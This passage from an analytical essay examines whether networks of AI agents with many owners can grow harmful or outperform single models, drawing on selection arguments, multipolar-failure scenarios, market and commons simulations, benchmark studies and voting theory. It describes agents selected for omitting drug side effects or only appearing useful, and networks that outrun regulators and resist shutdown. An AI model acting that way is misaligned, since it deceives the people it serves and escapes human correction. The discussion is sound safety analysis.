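Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection doesn't require genes. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: members of a population differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents differ because owners adapt them to different jobs. They resemble earlier agents because developers copy and customise what already works, and they spread at different rates because customers drop the ones they like less. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, say that populations of language-model agents meet all three conditions. They describe a new generation as the point when users who are doing badly switch to new agents.

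Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait changes in frequency. If agents copy one another faithfully, it reduces to

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for an agent with the trait and 0 for one without it, so *z̄* is the share of agents that have the trait. An agent leaves *w* copies in the next period, and *w̄* is the average of *w*.

Suppose 1% of the agents that summarise drug trials omit the side effects. They do less work per job, so each leaves 1.1 copies a month, while the others leave 1. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.00099. Their share rises only from 1% to about 1.1% in the first month, but after 49 months they are the majority. If owners replaced their agents every day, this would take 49 days. Hendrycks emphasises that the number of generations matters more than the time, and that AI generations could be very short.

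Hendrycks expects the successful agents to be selfish, meaning that they spread their own design at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will usually do better. A product can also spread by only appearing useful. He argues that less scrupulous agents will outcompete any that developers build to put others first.

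The three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not that those traits will be bad. Farmers have used the same process to breed gentler cattle. Boudry, replying in 2026 to a similar warning, called AI "domesticated, not feral". Heylighen worries less about selfish AI than about submissive chatbots that flatter people who hold unhealthy beliefs. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects people to do the selecting at first, by deciding which systems get computing resources.

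The outcome depends heavily on how well people make that choice. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages that reproduce faster when people reward them for helping. In this model, selection can favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, but it favours no helpful behaviour if people target their rewards too inaccurately. The charity in Lisbon, which can't spot the missing side effects, rewards a careless agent as much as a careful one.

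Hendrycks's argument therefore holds only if there is competition, owners copy whatever earns the most, customers miss some of the harm or don't care about it, and nobody can remove a harmful agent that makes money.

### A market that bred bad calculators

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested the selection argument directly. They gave slightly different instructions to 20 copies of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked them all the same arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units of money. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each copy paid one unit for every word or word fragment it wrote.

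When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters copied one of the five most profitable agents, asked the model to reword the copy's instructions, and replaced the bankrupt agent with the copy. The agents never learned the payment rule or how well they had done, so none could plan to exploit the rule.

Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined agents for mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged them for writing. The model needs to write out its working to get these sums right, so selecting for short answers also selected for wrong ones. By the end, agents had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. When Pilgrim and colleagues replaced agents at random, accuracy didn't fall and may have risen slightly, so the rewording of agents' instructions doesn't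 explain the fall on its own.

This result supports Hendrycks's claim that a population can acquire a harmful trait that no agent intends and no rule mentions. It also supports his critics, because the market that fined mistakes produced good calculators. The second market paid for wrong answers. Few customers would knowingly do that, but those who can't check the work may do it without realising. The agents never traded with one another, so the experiment can't show how selection would work among agents that hire and pay each other.

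### A web of companies that nobody runs

Critch (2021) is more interested in how automated businesses would interact. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which software makes management decisions better than managers do. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. Automated companies in mining, construction and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another, faster than any regulator can follow. They sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they are doing harm. Each company roughly maximises production. Eventually they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

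Critch tells the story three ways. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competition removes the slower companies. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, a process that tends to reach the same result no matter which agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. It hardly matters who walks in front, and if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

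Critch thinks it would be confusing to call such a process an agent. But his web of companies might count as one under the predictive definition that Jørgensen and colleagues use, because the goal "maximise production" correctly predicts how the web responds when engineers, managers or banks change their behaviour.

One objection is that a company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also automate everything, join the same web and produce just as cheaply. Competition doesn't explain why such a company would then use its profits to poison its own shareholders. In Critch's scenario, companies do this partly because of a separate assumption, that their AI systems' true objectives are opaque and slightly wrong. But faithful companies could do much the same thing if each company's shareholders gained from its pollution while everyone shared the damage.

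To follow Critch's story, an agent network would also have to obtain its own electricity, chips and repairs. The Lisbon network can't do any of this. If people stopped maintaining its servers, it would fail within weeks, and probably much sooner.

### Losing influence without a hostile AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. The argument doesn't require AI systems to seek power or to coordinate against people.

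If AI does most of the work, this connection weakens. A company that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies can use their money to influence its laws. People might remain rich but direct a shrinking share of the economy, or they might be unable to afford land and energy because AI companies outbid them.

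On this view, the important thing about an agent network is where its spending starts. In the Lisbon example, B pays C only because a charity has paid for a summary. If most jobs instead began with one agent ordering improvements to another, the network could grow quickly while the wishes of charities and patients had less and less effect on it. Bittensor already pays miners for work that no customer has bought, although the investors who give its tokens their value are still people.

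People would presumably still own many of the agents and could tell them what to do with the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the work may be too fast and complicated for owners to oversee, and that some AI systems may effectively own themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. Mass unemployment, for example, might lead voters to demand limits on AI long before they lost the power to impose them.

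### Whether agents can agree to hold back

Competition is less dangerous if the competitors can agree on limits, as fishing communities sometimes do. Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested whether language models can do this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), using a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The agents can catch 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If they catch 12 each, the lake falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and is empty in the third.

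Piatti and colleagues also used a pasture and a river with the same arithmetic. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, and most models never managed it. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four cooperative agents, GPT-4o's figure fell to 33.3%, although in some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. Conversation reduced overuse by 21%. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their actions. That is a different problem from selection for greed, and better models might do better.

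Rehm's follow-up, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), let the agents make binding laws. An agent wrote each law as a short program, software tested it, and the five agents voted on it. Agents starved if they couldn't catch or save enough to live on. Rehm used eight models and ran each condition 40 times. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

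| Fish available | No laws | Laws by majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than enough for five | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough for five | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Eventually enough for only four | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is large, but it wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. In the worst case, the agents could have saved the group by removing a member. They often proposed this, but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the member to be removed. When Rehm repeatedly put one such law to a vote, it passed 8% of the time if it immediately named the member to be removed and 55% if the removal came later. Letting one agent enact laws by itself raised survival to 15%, which wasn't a significant improvement either. A shared reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%.

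Agents on an open network might similarly agree on rules that place little burden on anyone, but fail to expel a profitable member. Neither fishing experiment copied successful agents, though, so neither included selection.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose one of three models and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Users then tended to copy others who earned more. In one game, the agents shared a forest. A greedy agent cut twice as much timber as a restrained one, but did less damage in a larger group. By the game's formulas, one greedy agent among four leaves the forest 16% smaller in the next round, while one among 64 leaves it less than 1% smaller.

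In groups of four, the population ended up with 91% of the best possible welfare, on a scale where the worst possible result is zero. In groups of 64, it ended up with 15%, and 81% of users had chosen selfish agents. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some happened to contain only public-spirited agents, and these groups earned so much that others copied them. The agents were anonymous and couldn't talk to or punish one another, so the result is a warning only about large networks with the same limits.

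### The case for dispersed control

This competition would not arise if there were only one developer. Hendrycks describes an optimistic story in which one laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI, sells it to everybody at a fair price and never abuses its position. He considers this highly improbable. Supporters of decentralisation would agree, and they worry about what a less admirable laboratory, or a government, would do with the same power.

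Goertzel wants AGI to develop in the open for this reason. He told Shapira that *The Prometheus Project*, a book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg that he found in the 1970s, influenced him early on. Feinberg expected machines more intelligent than people within decades, and proposed that the United Nations distribute computers around the world so that everyone could vote on what to do with those machines. Goertzel also thinks that a beneficial superintelligence may be the only thing that can stop humanity from destroying itself, so he sees a drawback in waiting for a trustworthy central authority.

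Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, argues that many private authorities are harder to corrupt, hack or capture than one central authority. Carlson suggests calculating how the chance of a successful attack falls as more AGIs have to approve the next generation. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting each AGI, independently of the others, and approval takes a majority of nine, the attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 1,100.

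Carlson's design would record each AGI's ethical rules publicly on a blockchain, to prevent secret changes. Every critical component would have an identity number and leave a record of its use, so that people or programs could trace a failure and shut down the part responsible. Others could also deny resources to an AGI that misbehaved.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued since 2023 for what he calls d/acc, where the "d" stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. People who can protect themselves have less need of a central authority strong enough to protect them, and such an authority might also be strong enough to oppress them.

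These arguments make a good case against trusting a single owner. If A's owner wants to do something terrible, the other owners can refuse to work with A, whereas if one company owns all the agents, there may be nobody inside it who can refuse. However, owners check one another well only when they want different things. If all four owners in Lisbon earn more by leaving out side effects, none of them has a reason to object. Carlson's calculation assumes nine independent approvals, but the nine parties would have the same incentive. Carlson also defines moral behaviour as voluntary exchange without force or fraud. He acknowledges that an AI might gain unlimited resources through trades to which everyone agreed, and Hendrycks and Critch have a very similar worry.

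### Who could stop it

Suppose copies of B now write most medical summaries, the summaries leave out side effects, and patients are dying. An automatic circuit breaker could pause the network, but somebody would still have to decide what to do next.

If the network works like Bittensor, validators with a majority of the stake could stop its payments to B's copies within hours by giving them a score of zero. This is probably the quickest remedy. However, these validators may be making money from B's success, and a few wallets often hold enough stake to block the others. B could also go on selling summaries privately, because a low score wouldn't shut down its copies.

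The losing side in the vote could split the chain by copying its records and continuing under different rules. Ethereum split in 2016, after an attacker took a large sum from an investment fund called The DAO. Most users moved to a version of the chain that returned the money, but some kept the original running, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. A split would let the charity and its allies leave for a network that checks for side effects. B would stay on the old network and might keep growing there if customers preferred its lower prices.

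The companies that host B's copies can switch them off whatever the blockchain records. So can the company that supplies B's language model, if B reaches that model over the internet. But B's owner may use many hosts in several countries. If there are ten, and each independently has a 90% chance of complying with a request to switch B off, the chance that all ten comply is 35%. If even one refuses, B may recover. Buterin suggested in 2025 that, in an emergency, governments could require large AI chips to stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. That would stop B even if a host refused, but it would give those bodies the kind of central power that a decentralised network is supposed to avoid.

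Courts could order B's owner, the hosts and the validators to act, and could punish them if they didn't. But the courts would need to know who these people were, and some might live in countries that don't cooperate. In one of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries relax their rules to keep up. By the time people ask for a shutdown, so many people depend on the companies that governments can't shut them down without a civil war. The Lisbon network could pose a smaller version of this problem if hospitals had stopped employing people who could read the trials, because an order to switch B off would then leave doctors with no summaries.

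## Whether a network of agents can do more than a single model

Hospitals would come to depend on the Lisbon network only if one good general model couldn't give them the same summaries for less money. Goertzel expects networks to do things that no single model can, because their members have different strengths, and Tomašev and colleagues think this is plausible. Researchers have begun to test the idea, mostly with small teams of language models on benchmarks (standard sets of problems).

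### What would count as a gain

A team of four agents may beat one agent simply because it does four times as much work. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore propose measuring a team's "collaboration gain":

Γ = Φₘ / Φₛ

Here Φₘ is the team's performance, and Φₛ is the best a single agent can do with the same total resources. Only a value above 1 counts as a gain from working together.

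Suppose the four Lisbon agents complete 60 jobs out of 100, 50% more than the 40 that one agent completes alone. If the lone agent completes 66 when it has the computing power of all four, Γ is 60/66, or 0.91, and the charity should hire one agent and run it for longer. The lone agent could also use the extra power to answer each question many times and return its most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

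Four copies of one model could pass this test too, so passing it is no argument for a network of different agents. A mixed team also has to beat an equally large team of copies of its best member.

### Tasks that split and tasks that don't

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, an orchestrator divided up the task and checked the results. In the third, three agents debated for three rounds. The fourth was a hybrid, with an orchestrator and members who could message one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the debating team "decentralized" because no agent directed the others, but the experimenters owned and ran all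 the agents.

The table gives the average share of tasks completed on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across many web pages) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
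| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

On the sixth benchmark, which tests work at a computer's command line, a single agent completed 34% of tasks, separate agents 35%, and the team with an orchestrator 28%. Across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

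The finance questions split into parts that agents can work on at the same time. One agent can read a company's filings while another looks for news about its regulators and a third studies its operations. In PlanCraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. The team then used up its budget on messages.

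The teams in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study probably used more computing power than the single agents, although the paper says their budgets were equal. The listed settings allow a single agent 10 steps and a debating team 27. Debating teams also had only about a third as many successes for the same amount of text processed, even though their overall success rate was nearly the same as that of single agents. This weakens the finance result, because some of the teams' gain may come from the extra computing. It strengthens the PlanCraft result, because teams did much worse there despite the extra computing.

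The study's best-known finding is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can do about 45% of the tasks. In the equation that Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted to their results, the effect of more agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of roughly 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, and could plausibly be anything from −0.074 to 0.155. When they allowed for the fact that results from the same benchmark resemble one another, the 0.236 was no longer statistically significant either. What remained significant was that scores are higher on tasks that single agents do well, which is hardly surprising.

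The 45% rule correctly predicted the outcome in 15 of 16 cases on two of the benchmarks, so it may be a fair rule of thumb. But it has large exceptions. Working alone, OpenAI's models answered 46.5% of the finance questions, and with an orchestrator they answered 79%. Whether a task can be divided seems to matter more than how well one agent already does it.

*PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from several studies. Where teams and single agents had the same number of steps, teams completed 4.2 percentage points fewer tasks on average, though this covers only 18 comparisons of 20 tasks each and two team designs. The exception is a set of results where the methods used comparable amounts of computing. There, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which models read and combine one another's drafts, beat it by 2.7 points. These advantages, if they hold up, are far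 too small to turn a group of narrow systems into a general one.

### What gets lost between agents

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win at equal cost. Let *X* be the eleven papers that B reads, *M* the message that B sends to A, and *Y* the correct answer to the charity's question. Since *M* depends only on *X*, a result called the data processing inequality applies:

I(*Y*; *M*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X*)

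Mutual information, I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Agent B's message about the papers can lose information about the answer, but it can't contain more than the papers do. An agent that reads the papers itself avoids this loss.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use this argument to predict when teams of agents can compete with a single agent. They gave single agents and teams equal amounts of reasoning for questions that require linking several facts. Across three families of models, single agents did as well as the teams or better. The argument assumes that an agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, which real models don't. For example, an agent given 400 papers may overlook the one that matters. They therefore expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its material badly, or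 when people are willing to spend more on computing.

Teams also fail for reasons unrelated to information theory. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems for building teams and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups. Some come from poor instructions or design, as when nobody told B that a summary must cover side effects. Others arise between agents, as when C translates an early draft because B never mentioned the later one. In the rest, no agent checks the result properly. Most of the models in the study are now several generations old. Better models presumably misunderstand each other less often, but they also make fewer mistakes alone, so it isn't obvious that teams will catch up with single models.

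Larger teams spend more of their effort on coordination. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that the number of turns needed for a task grows as 2.72(*n* + 0.5)^1.724, where *n* is the number of agents. A single agent needed about 7 turns, and by this formula ten agents would need about 157, though the largest team they tested had nine. One older Google model did best with seven agents, while debating teams using a stronger one did best with fewer.

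*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams of agents building apps. Each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, but agents have less to do when more share the work. The total amount of text processed kept rising as the teams grew.

None of these experiments involved thousands of agents that could choose their own partners. An open network might avoid the problem if each agent interacts with only a few others. Still, the results count against the idea that adding agents alone makes a network more capable.

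### Whether different models make different mistakes

If three agents each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. A mixed network's advantage over copies of one model therefore depends on how much its members' mistakes differ.

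In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

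Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a mixed network, because its owners would want to combine the most accurate models.

In Lisbon, this would make D less useful as an auditor. Suppose B and D would both misread 100 figures, each with three tempting wrong values. If they chose among these at random, they would differ in about 67 cases, and D would fail the summary in those cases. If they agreed 60% of the time, D would fail it in only 40 cases and approve the other 60 wrong figures. Kim, Garg and colleagues found something similar when they used one model to judge others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

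They also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the models had ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% received none. Some of this agreement between models is desirable, since badly qualified applicants should be rejected often. Still, applying to 20 employers with separate systems gave applicants much less of a second chance than it appeared to.

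Part of the agreement between models on multiple-choice questions may come from the questions themselves. An especially plausible wrong answer would mislead models that reason independently in the same way. Errors in the answer key could also make accurate models look more alike than they are, because two models that both find the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. But these explanations don't so easily account for the pair of models from separate companies, Google and Writer, that gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

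Direct tests of mixed teams are rarer. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 on web research, nearly all of which combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made only of the stronger model. Mixed debating teams scored 2 points higher on average, and two copies of GPT-5 with one copy of the smallest model in its family scored 56%, compared with 50% for copies of GPT-5 alone. The test had only about 100 questions, so that six-point difference could easily be luck.

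The paper also gives two scores for a team of the stronger Claude model, 32% in one place and 43% in another, so a mixed team that scored 42% looks either much better or slightly worse. Only one of the 13 teams mixed models from different companies. It paired a Google orchestrator with OpenAI workers and scored 17%, 20 points below the comparison team. One poor result isn't enough to tell whether mixing models from different companies helps, and this is the kind of mix that an open network would mostly offer.

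### The case for millions of agents

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Holos*, think general intelligence will come from a large and varied society of agents rather than one ever-larger model. They have built a platform, also called Holos, to host millions of agents.

Most of these agents are inactive at any given time, stored as character profiles in a database. To create them, the platform uses material from benchmarks, websites and anonymised user records to generate combinations of a role, a quality and a task, such as a senior analyst who cares about privacy and draws charts of financial reports. A language model discards combinations that make no sense and writes several profiles for each of the rest. When a job arrives, the platform activates a suitable profile, connects it to a language model, and gives it tools from a library of more than 8,000 tool servers. An algorithm favours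 tools that differ from one another, so that agents with similar roles don't all get the same set.

This makes a very large population easy to create, but the number of profiles is a poor measure of its variety. All of these agents start from one standard template, and a million profiles could run on a handful of language models. Two agents with different job titles but the same underlying model will probably share many mistakes. Holos also accepts outside agents through the Agent2Agent protocol, which could add more variety. To show that the society is more intelligent than its best member, Nie and colleagues would have to compare the two using the same computing power.

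The "no free lunch" theorem gives no reason to prefer a network of agents to a single model. According to the theorem, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible tasks. Proponents of networks rest part of their case on this, concluding that no single model can be good at everything. But a network is also a method for turning problems into answers, so the theorem applies to it too.

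Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, start from the same theorem but add an assumption that real tasks have structure. They imagine *K* separate tasks, each of which is simpler than the world as a whole. A single model has to find one setting of its parameters that suits all *K* tasks, so it may end up with a compromise that is ideal for none. A network can send each problem to a specialist. If *N* is the number of training examples, they estimate the errors as roughly

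single model: *N*^(−1/*D*)

network: *K* × *N*^(−1/*d*)

Here *D* is the number of dimensions needed to describe all the tasks together, and *d* is the number needed for the most complicated single task.

If there are ten tasks, *D* is 20 and *d* is 5, a million examples give an error of 0.50 for the single model and 0.63 for the network. With a billion examples, the errors are 0.35 and 0.16. The network has the higher error at first because it divides the examples among specialists, but its error falls much faster as examples are added.

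The derivation assumes that the tasks separate perfectly and that the network almost always picks the right specialist. Picking the right specialist is a large part of what a general intelligence would have to do. The derivation also assumes that a single model can't discover the separate tasks. In practice, large models can behave differently depending on what they are asked, and some contain their own specialised parts and a mechanism for choosing among them, a design called a mixture of experts, which Liao and colleagues discuss. Their mathematics supports specialisation, but one company can build all the specialists or put them inside one model.

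### Single models in late 2026

The patchwork hypothesis was persuasive partly because the models available in 2025 were limited. That argument is much weaker after METR's 16-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because a customer who once needed several agents for a day's programming might now need one.

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one.

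The assessment lists Astra's scores as 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 72.6% on a test of using a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench. Some proposed tests of general intelligence had not yet been tried on Astra directly. Astra's abilities are still uneven, as the patchwork hypothesis requires, but the gaps are in different places from those of 2025 and may not last long.

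Astra was also tested on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. This fits Tran and Kiela's argument, although the comparison didn't test teams of agents. Keeping one line of reasoning intact can matter a great deal, and agents that hand work to one another usually pass on a short message without the reasoning.

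Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its internal platform was running about 30,000 agents at a time. In OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, an unreleased model wrote the proof and Astra helped to verify it. AGI Society notes that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems achieve together. OpenAI's use of two models is the patchwork idea on a small scale, but one company owned both and could direct or stop them. The largest populations of agents that laboratories have reported are decentralised only in their computation.

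### When a mixed network would still pay

A mixed network doesn't have to be more intelligent than the best single model to survive. It may be enough to be cheaper. Say a general model charges *g* for a job, while a specialist charges *c* and fails a fraction *f* of the time. The customer pays *k* to check the specialist's work and goes to the general model if it has failed. Hiring the specialist first saves money if

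*c* + *k* + *fg* < *g*

If a general model costs 1 token and a specialist costs 0.2 but fails 20% of the time, the specialist is worth hiring as long as checking its work costs less than 0.6 tokens. If the general model's price falls to 0.3 tokens, checking has to cost less than 0.04. Cheap specialists therefore do best when the leading models stay expensive and the specialists' work is easy to check. Translating a web page might qualify, but a medical summary probably wouldn't, because finding what the specialist left out takes nearly as much work as rewriting it.

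Private information gives networks a more lasting advantage. The data processing inequality favours a single agent only if that agent can read everything the team can. C's owner won't share its collection of medical sentences, and a hospital may be legally unable to give its patients' records to an outside company. An agent inside the hospital could answer questions about the records without releasing them. A model without access to the records couldn't replace that agent, however intelligent it was. The same is true of an agent that controls a laboratory or has a licence that others lack.

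Customers might also pay for a check by a rival company's model, even if the rival is a little less accurate. The check is worth the money only where the two models tend to make different mistakes, so auditors would have to measure whether they do, rather than just count the companies involved. Finally, a team can save time on work that divides as easily as the finance questions did, though copies of a single model might do just as well.

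These conditions favour a network with many owners, but the general intelligence wouldn't necessarily be spread among them. The most capable model could take the charity's request, do most of the thinking itself, and hire the hospital's agent or C for the parts it couldn't do. Each specialist would keep its own business, but the owner of the central model would decide who got the work.

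## Whether the members' goals can be combined into one coherent goal

If one company's model assigns all the work, the network may pursue only that company's goal. When control is shared, the members instead have to combine their goals by voting, trading or negotiating. Economists and philosophers developed much of the theory of how to do this with people in mind, but it applies to any agents with different goals.

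### A vote that goes round in circles

Suppose the Lisbon network's founders ask agents A, B and C to vote on what the network should improve first: speed, accuracy or cost.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | speed | accuracy | cost |
| B | accuracy | cost | speed |
| C | cost | speed | accuracy |

In a network that decides by majority vote among three agents, A and C prefer speed to accuracy, A and B prefer accuracy to low cost, and B and C prefer low cost to speed. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle. No utility function can represent them, because speed would need a higher number than accuracy, accuracy than low cost, and low cost than speed.

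The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever decides the order of the votes. If the agents first choose between speed and accuracy and then compare the winner with cost, cost wins. If they start with accuracy and cost, speed wins, and if they start with cost and speed, accuracy wins. Cycles can also waste money. If the network pays 5 tokens for each change of priority, and a majority thinks each change is worth it, the network can spend 15 tokens and return to its original priority.

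If three agents ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle, though the risk grows with the number of options. Agents that run on the same language model would probably have similar rankings, which would make cycles rarer.

Giving more votes to agents with more stake doesn't necessarily remove the cycle. If A, B and C hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the stake, any two of them can still outvote the third, so the cycle remains. If A holds 55%, the cycle disappears, but only because A can outvote B and C combined.

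### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have similar trouble. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning the members' rankings into a single ranking can meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | What it means for the Lisbon network |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings the agents have |
| Collective rationality | The result ranks every option, with no cycles |
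| Unanimity | If every agent ranks accuracy above cost, so does the network |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The network's ranking of speed against accuracy depends only on how the agents rank those two |
| No dictator | There is no agent whose preferences always become the network's |

A network can have a coherent goal only if one of the other four conditions is dropped. Few people would want to drop unanimity. Allowing a dictator would make the goal coherent but end decentralised control.

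Many practical rules give up independence. One such rule has each agent give two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. If three of five agents rank speed first, accuracy second and cost third, and the other two prefer accuracy, then speed, then cost, speed wins by 8 points to 7. But those two agents can make accuracy win by 7 points to 6 if they pretend to prefer cost to speed, even though cost has no chance of winning.

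The remaining possibility is to give up unrestricted domain, which is safe if the members disagree in a simple enough way. For example, if they are voting on how many figures D should check, and each agent prefers numbers closer to its own ideal, there will be no cycle, and the ideal of the agent in the middle will beat every alternative. An open network can't count on this, because anyone can join with any preferences.

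### Consistent members, inconsistent network

Majority votes on several connected yes-or-no questions can produce answers that contradict each other, even though two options can't form a cycle. List and Pettit (2002) showed this in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* and call it the discursive dilemma.

The Lisbon network might replace its single auditor with three (D, F and G). It has a rule that the charity should receive a summary if and only if the figures are right and the summary covers the side effects.

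| Auditor | Are the figures right? | Does it cover the side effects? | Should the charity receive it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | yes | no | no |
| F | no | yes | no |
| G | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each auditor's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. A majority votes that the summary passes the first test, a majority votes that it passes the second, and a majority still votes that the charity shouldn't receive it.

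Every member can even reject a conclusion when a majority accepts each of the reasons for it. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three vote against buying the guard, although each condition has the support of two workers.

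Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a single choice between two options, majority voting is the only procedure that meets a few attractive conditions, including that all votes count equally. The problem therefore comes from the connections between questions. List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule doesn't remove it, because no rule can treat all members alike, treat all questions alike, accept any consistent set of opinions, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

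The table shows why. Two auditors think the figures are right, two think the summary covers the side effects, and two think it fails at least one of these tests. A rule that treats all members equally and all questions equally must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory because the summary can't pass both tests and also fail one. Rejecting them is also contradictory because rejecting the third implies that the summary passes both tests, while rejecting the first two implies that it fails both.

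List and Pettit discuss six ways out, four of which they consider workable:

- **Convergence.** The members could talk until their opinions are similar enough for majority voting to work. One sufficient condition, for an odd number of members, is that they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no. The majority's answers are then those of the member in the middle. Auditors that ran on the same model might converge easily, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes.
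- **Authority.** One member could decide, perhaps only when the majority's answers conflict, and the others could have a right of appeal. Company directors often have this role.
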